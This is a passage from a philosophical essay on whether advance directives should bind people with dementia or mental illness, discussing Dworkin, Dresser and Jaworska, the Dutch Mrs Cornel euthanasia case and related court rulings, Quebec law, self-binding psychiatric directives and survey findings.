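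Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected that doctors can now affect only Margo's present and future. It is unfortunate if her old interests go unfulfilled, but letting her die won't help the woman who signed the directive. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Dworkin could reply that we would preserve the sailor's boat for his sake, although he is dead. That example shows that an old critical interest can still count. It doesn't show that the interest outweighs a happy life, because looking after a boat harms nobody, whereas Margo would lose all the days she could have spent painting.

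Dresser also raised the possibility that a patient with severe dementia is no longer the person who signed the advance directive. Dworkin thought personal identity survives even the most serious dementia, but accepted that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if he was wrong.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's claim that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She points out that governing one's own life takes both the ability to value things and the ability to work out how to act on those values. In the middle stages of Alzheimer's, a patient may still have values but be too forgetful and confused to act on them. She may once have prized her independence so much that she refused to live with the disease, and now care most about her family. Jaworska holds that being able to value things is enough to give the patient's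 present interests authority, and that caregivers should help her act on them.

Taking patients' values seriously doesn't mean giving them everything they ask for. Jaworska discusses someone with dementia who badly wants a new truck but doesn't see that buying it would endanger his grandchildren's financial security, which he also values. A helper guided by his values would try to talk him out of the purchase.

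Whether Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska would give Margo antibiotics depends partly on what her painting means to her. If she paints only because it is pleasant, Dworkin would withhold them and Dresser would probably give them. Jaworska's 1999 argument wouldn't support giving them in this case, but Jaworska has since argued that a patient's interest in survival can outweigh even a serious earlier interest in how her life story ends.

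Suppose instead that Margo takes pride in her pictures and wants her granddaughter to have one. Jaworska would then agree with Dresser that Margo should get the antibiotics. Dworkin would still withhold them because Margo is too confused to run her own life. If Margo were terrified for most of the day, Dresser would have much less reason to override the directive, and all three might let her die.

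Franklin-Hall argues that neither a patient's past perspective nor her present one has exclusive authority. This seems right about Margo, since it would be strange to treat either her directive or her happiness as worthless. But her doctor must either give her antibiotics or withhold them, and so can't act on both.

### A written request in the Netherlands

In *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, Wijsbek and Nys (2022) discuss a Dutch woman they call Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. When she received the same diagnosis in 2012, she wrote a request for euthanasia and stated that she definitely didn't want to live in an institution for people with dementia. She updated the request in 2015 and entered a nursing home against her will in March 2016.

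She was much less happy there than Margo. A former teacher, she tried to organise the other residents as if they were her pupils, and hit and bit staff who intervened. At night, she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when the geriatrician Marinou Arends asked whether she should help her die, Mrs Cornel looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Arends asked her three times, and she never said yes.

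Arends consulted the family, the treatment team and two independent physicians. All agreed that Mrs Cornel was incompetent, that she was suffering unbearably and that her situation met the conditions in her directive. Without telling Mrs Cornel, Arends put a sedative in her coffee and later injected more. Mrs Cornel half rose while Arends was injecting the next drug, and her son-in-law laid her back. Arends took the movement for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed. Mrs Cornel's daughter told the court that Arends had freed her mother from a "mental prison", according to DutchNews.nl (2020).

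The earlier wish was less clear than this suggests. In 2012, Mrs Cornel had asked to be given euthanasia while she was "still passably conscious" and could no longer live at home. In 2015, she changed this to "when I deem the time is right". Taken literally, the new wording reserved the decision for her, and she never said that the time had come. But the Dutch medical association still required patients to confirm such requests, and a geriatrician had told her so, so she may have written what she thought the rules demanded. This reading is plausible, but it means that other people had to decide what her earlier wish was before they could enforce it.

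Arends was the first doctor to stand trial for allegedly breaking the Dutch euthanasia law of 2002. According to *Mutatis Mutandis on Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, five bodies ruled on the case in four years. A district court acquitted her, while a disciplinary committee gave her a warning because it thought there was no room to interpret the written request. In April 2020, the Supreme Court upheld the reasoning behind the acquittal and rejected the committee's. Its rulings had no legal consequences for Arends because, as the court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* explains, it was clarifying the law for future cases.

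In its summary of the ruling, the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) holds that a doctor may act on a written request if the patient specifically asked for euthanasia in case dementia left her unable to express her will. She must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor has reason to consult two independent physicians, may take account of other evidence of what she meant, and may sedate her first if she is likely to behave unpredictably. The doctor can't go ahead if her words or behaviour show that her condition isn't the one she described. Under these rules, a contented patient like Margo couldn't receive euthanasia whatever she had signed, so the court didn't simply adopt Dworkin's view.

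Later that year, the committees that review euthanasia cases relaxed their guidance to doctors (DutchNews.nl, *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients*, 2020). Euthanasia for people with advanced dementia had been very rare, with fewer than 20 cases between the law's introduction in 2002 and the trial in 2019 (Medical Xpress, 2020). There were two such cases in 2018, although about 147 people with some degree of dementia received euthanasia that year. Most of them could presumably still ask for it themselves.

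Wijsbek and Nys think asking Mrs Cornel to confirm her request made no sense, because she didn't understand what euthanasia was and couldn't recognise herself in a mirror. They also sympathise with people who think it is wrong to kill a conscious human being who doesn't know what is about to happen. The philosopher Emily Walsh objects that dementia is a transformative experience in Paul's sense, so people may wrongly expect it to be horrible. But Mrs Cornel had seen dementia in her own family, and by all accounts her fears came true.

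Some people wouldn't be reassured to hear that they might be happy with dementia. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh says that the prospect of contentedly watching *Teletubbies* would only complete the horror for him. He also denies that dementia is a change of mind, because the patient has only lost sight of her old values and hasn't rejected them as Saul did when he became Paul. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Mrs Cornel had revoked her request. It doesn't settle Margo's case, because we still need a reason why values she has lost sight of should outweigh a life she enjoys.

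Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical aid in dying since 30 October 2024. A person with a serious and incurable illness that will leave her unable to consent can describe in advance the symptoms at which she wants to die. Once she has those symptoms, she must also appear to be suffering unbearably, and doctors must respect a refusal. If Mrs Cornel had told a doctor there that it would be going too far, the doctor would have had to decide whether she was refusing.

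### Asking for treatment one will refuse

During a manic episode, a woman with bipolar disorder may sleep three hours a night, feel better than ever and start selling her house to fund a business. She sees no reason to take medicine. Between episodes, she may dread doing this again. In a **self-binding directive**, she can ask her doctors to treat her when she next becomes manic, even if she refuses then, much as Ulysses asked his crew to keep him tied to the mast.

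Dutch law provides for such directives. The patient writes one with a clinician while she is competent, stating which signs of illness should lead to treatment and what treatment she should get. A court must still authorise the treatment before doctors can impose it.

In 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues published a study of comments from 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder. Self-binding directives were endorsed by 82%, and most of these supporters said that illness distorted their thinking. Another 12% rejected the idea and 7% were ambivalent. Opponents doubted that the directives would work in practice or worried about human rights, and some thought that their judgement was valid even when they were ill. The respondents knew the illness from experience, but people who volunteer for such a survey may not be typical, and some who endorse a directive might not sign one.

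A person with bipolar disorder also recovers, unlike someone with advanced dementia, and can then decide whether to keep the directive. Schelling doubted that gratitude after the event proves much, but a woman who renews her directive after being treated against her will is accepting the same treatment again, knowing what it is like. If she revokes it instead, her doctors no longer have an earlier wish to enforce.

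Deciding when treatment should begin is harder. The directive would help most in the first days of an episode, before she has sold the house. But she may still be competent then, and Dworkin would let a competent Jehovah's Witness change his mind. To treat her then, her doctors would have to show either that early mania has taken away her competence or that a competent person can lose the right to reconsider. A court hearing protects her against a hasty decision, but it takes time.

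### For oneself and for other people

Lawyers and philosophers have mostly favoured the competent wish, but the public seems to disagree. Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, asked 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51 to imagine someone who states a wish about treatment while competent. After a 30-second film of nature to suggest the passing of time, the participants learned that this person was now in their seventies, had Alzheimer's and wanted the opposite. The person also had a fatal illness that doctors could probably cure. Some participants imagined themselves in this position, and others a close friend or a stranger. This is how many would have followed the later wish:

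| Whose treatment it was | Earlier refusal, later wish for treatment | Earlier wish for treatment, later refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 59% | 54% |
| A close friend's | 77% | 63% |
| A stranger's | 78% | 64% |

Most people followed the later wish even when they imagined the case was their own, but they did so more often for others, and they treated friends much like strangers. People who choose for a patient are supposed to do what the patient would have wanted. If these answers are a guide, people making that choice may override the patient's directive more often than the patient would have liked.

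Toomey and colleagues suggest that people judge themselves and strangers differently because they know their own present values directly. Only about half of the participants who imagined themselves with Alzheimer's thought they would still be their true self, while 59% to 75% of those who imagined a stranger with the disease thought the stranger would be. The researchers described all the patients' mental abilities in the same way, so participants can't have been judging by competence alone.

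But every patient who wanted treatment was generally happy, and every patient who refused it was generally depressed, so participants may have been responding to the patient's mood as much as to her wish. More participants thought the happy stranger was still his true self than thought so of the depressed stranger, which fits the earlier finding that people tend to see the true self as good. The researchers also avoided saying that the earlier wish was in writing, because they didn't want participants to worry about the law. A signed directive might have influenced participants more.

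### Earlier and later selves as parties

Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied to law the economists' idea that one person contains several selves. Shefrin and Thaler had sided with the self who plans, but Posner (1997), in *Are We One Self or Multiple Selves?*, gives neither the planner nor the present self priority. If the law treats them as separate parties, a judge can ask what each would gain or lose without asking which is authentic. Margo's directive then looks more like a contract binding somebody who never signed it than like a promise she made to herself.

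Treating the selves as separate doesn't always favour the later one. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that if dementia leaves someone who is no longer a person, the earlier person keeps "something like a property right" over what happens to her. This is hard to accept about Margo, who, unlike a piece of property, can be happy or frightened. Posner considers someone who kills herself now to spare her future self from suffering. He notes that we could see the future self as harming the present self without compensating her.

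If doctors never acted on written requests, someone like Mrs Cornel, with her diagnosis and determined to avoid a nursing home, might ask for euthanasia while she was still happy at home with her husband. A directive that doctors will honour gives her a reason to wait. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation*, the legislature wanted to spare people hopeless suffering if they had requested euthanasia in advance while competent. Neither reason for honouring a directive depends on whether Mrs Cornel's true values were those of the teacher who wrote the request or those of the woman she became in the nursing home.

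The same is true of the other rules. A court can enforce a psychiatric directive because the patient will have to live with any debts she runs up while manic once she recovers, even if the court thinks she is as much herself when manic. It can let a competent patient change his mind because giving doctors the power to overrule him would be dangerous, even if he is betraying everything he believes. So Multifoliaterose's doctor can give him the heart without knowing whether what he wrote about himself on the forum was right.
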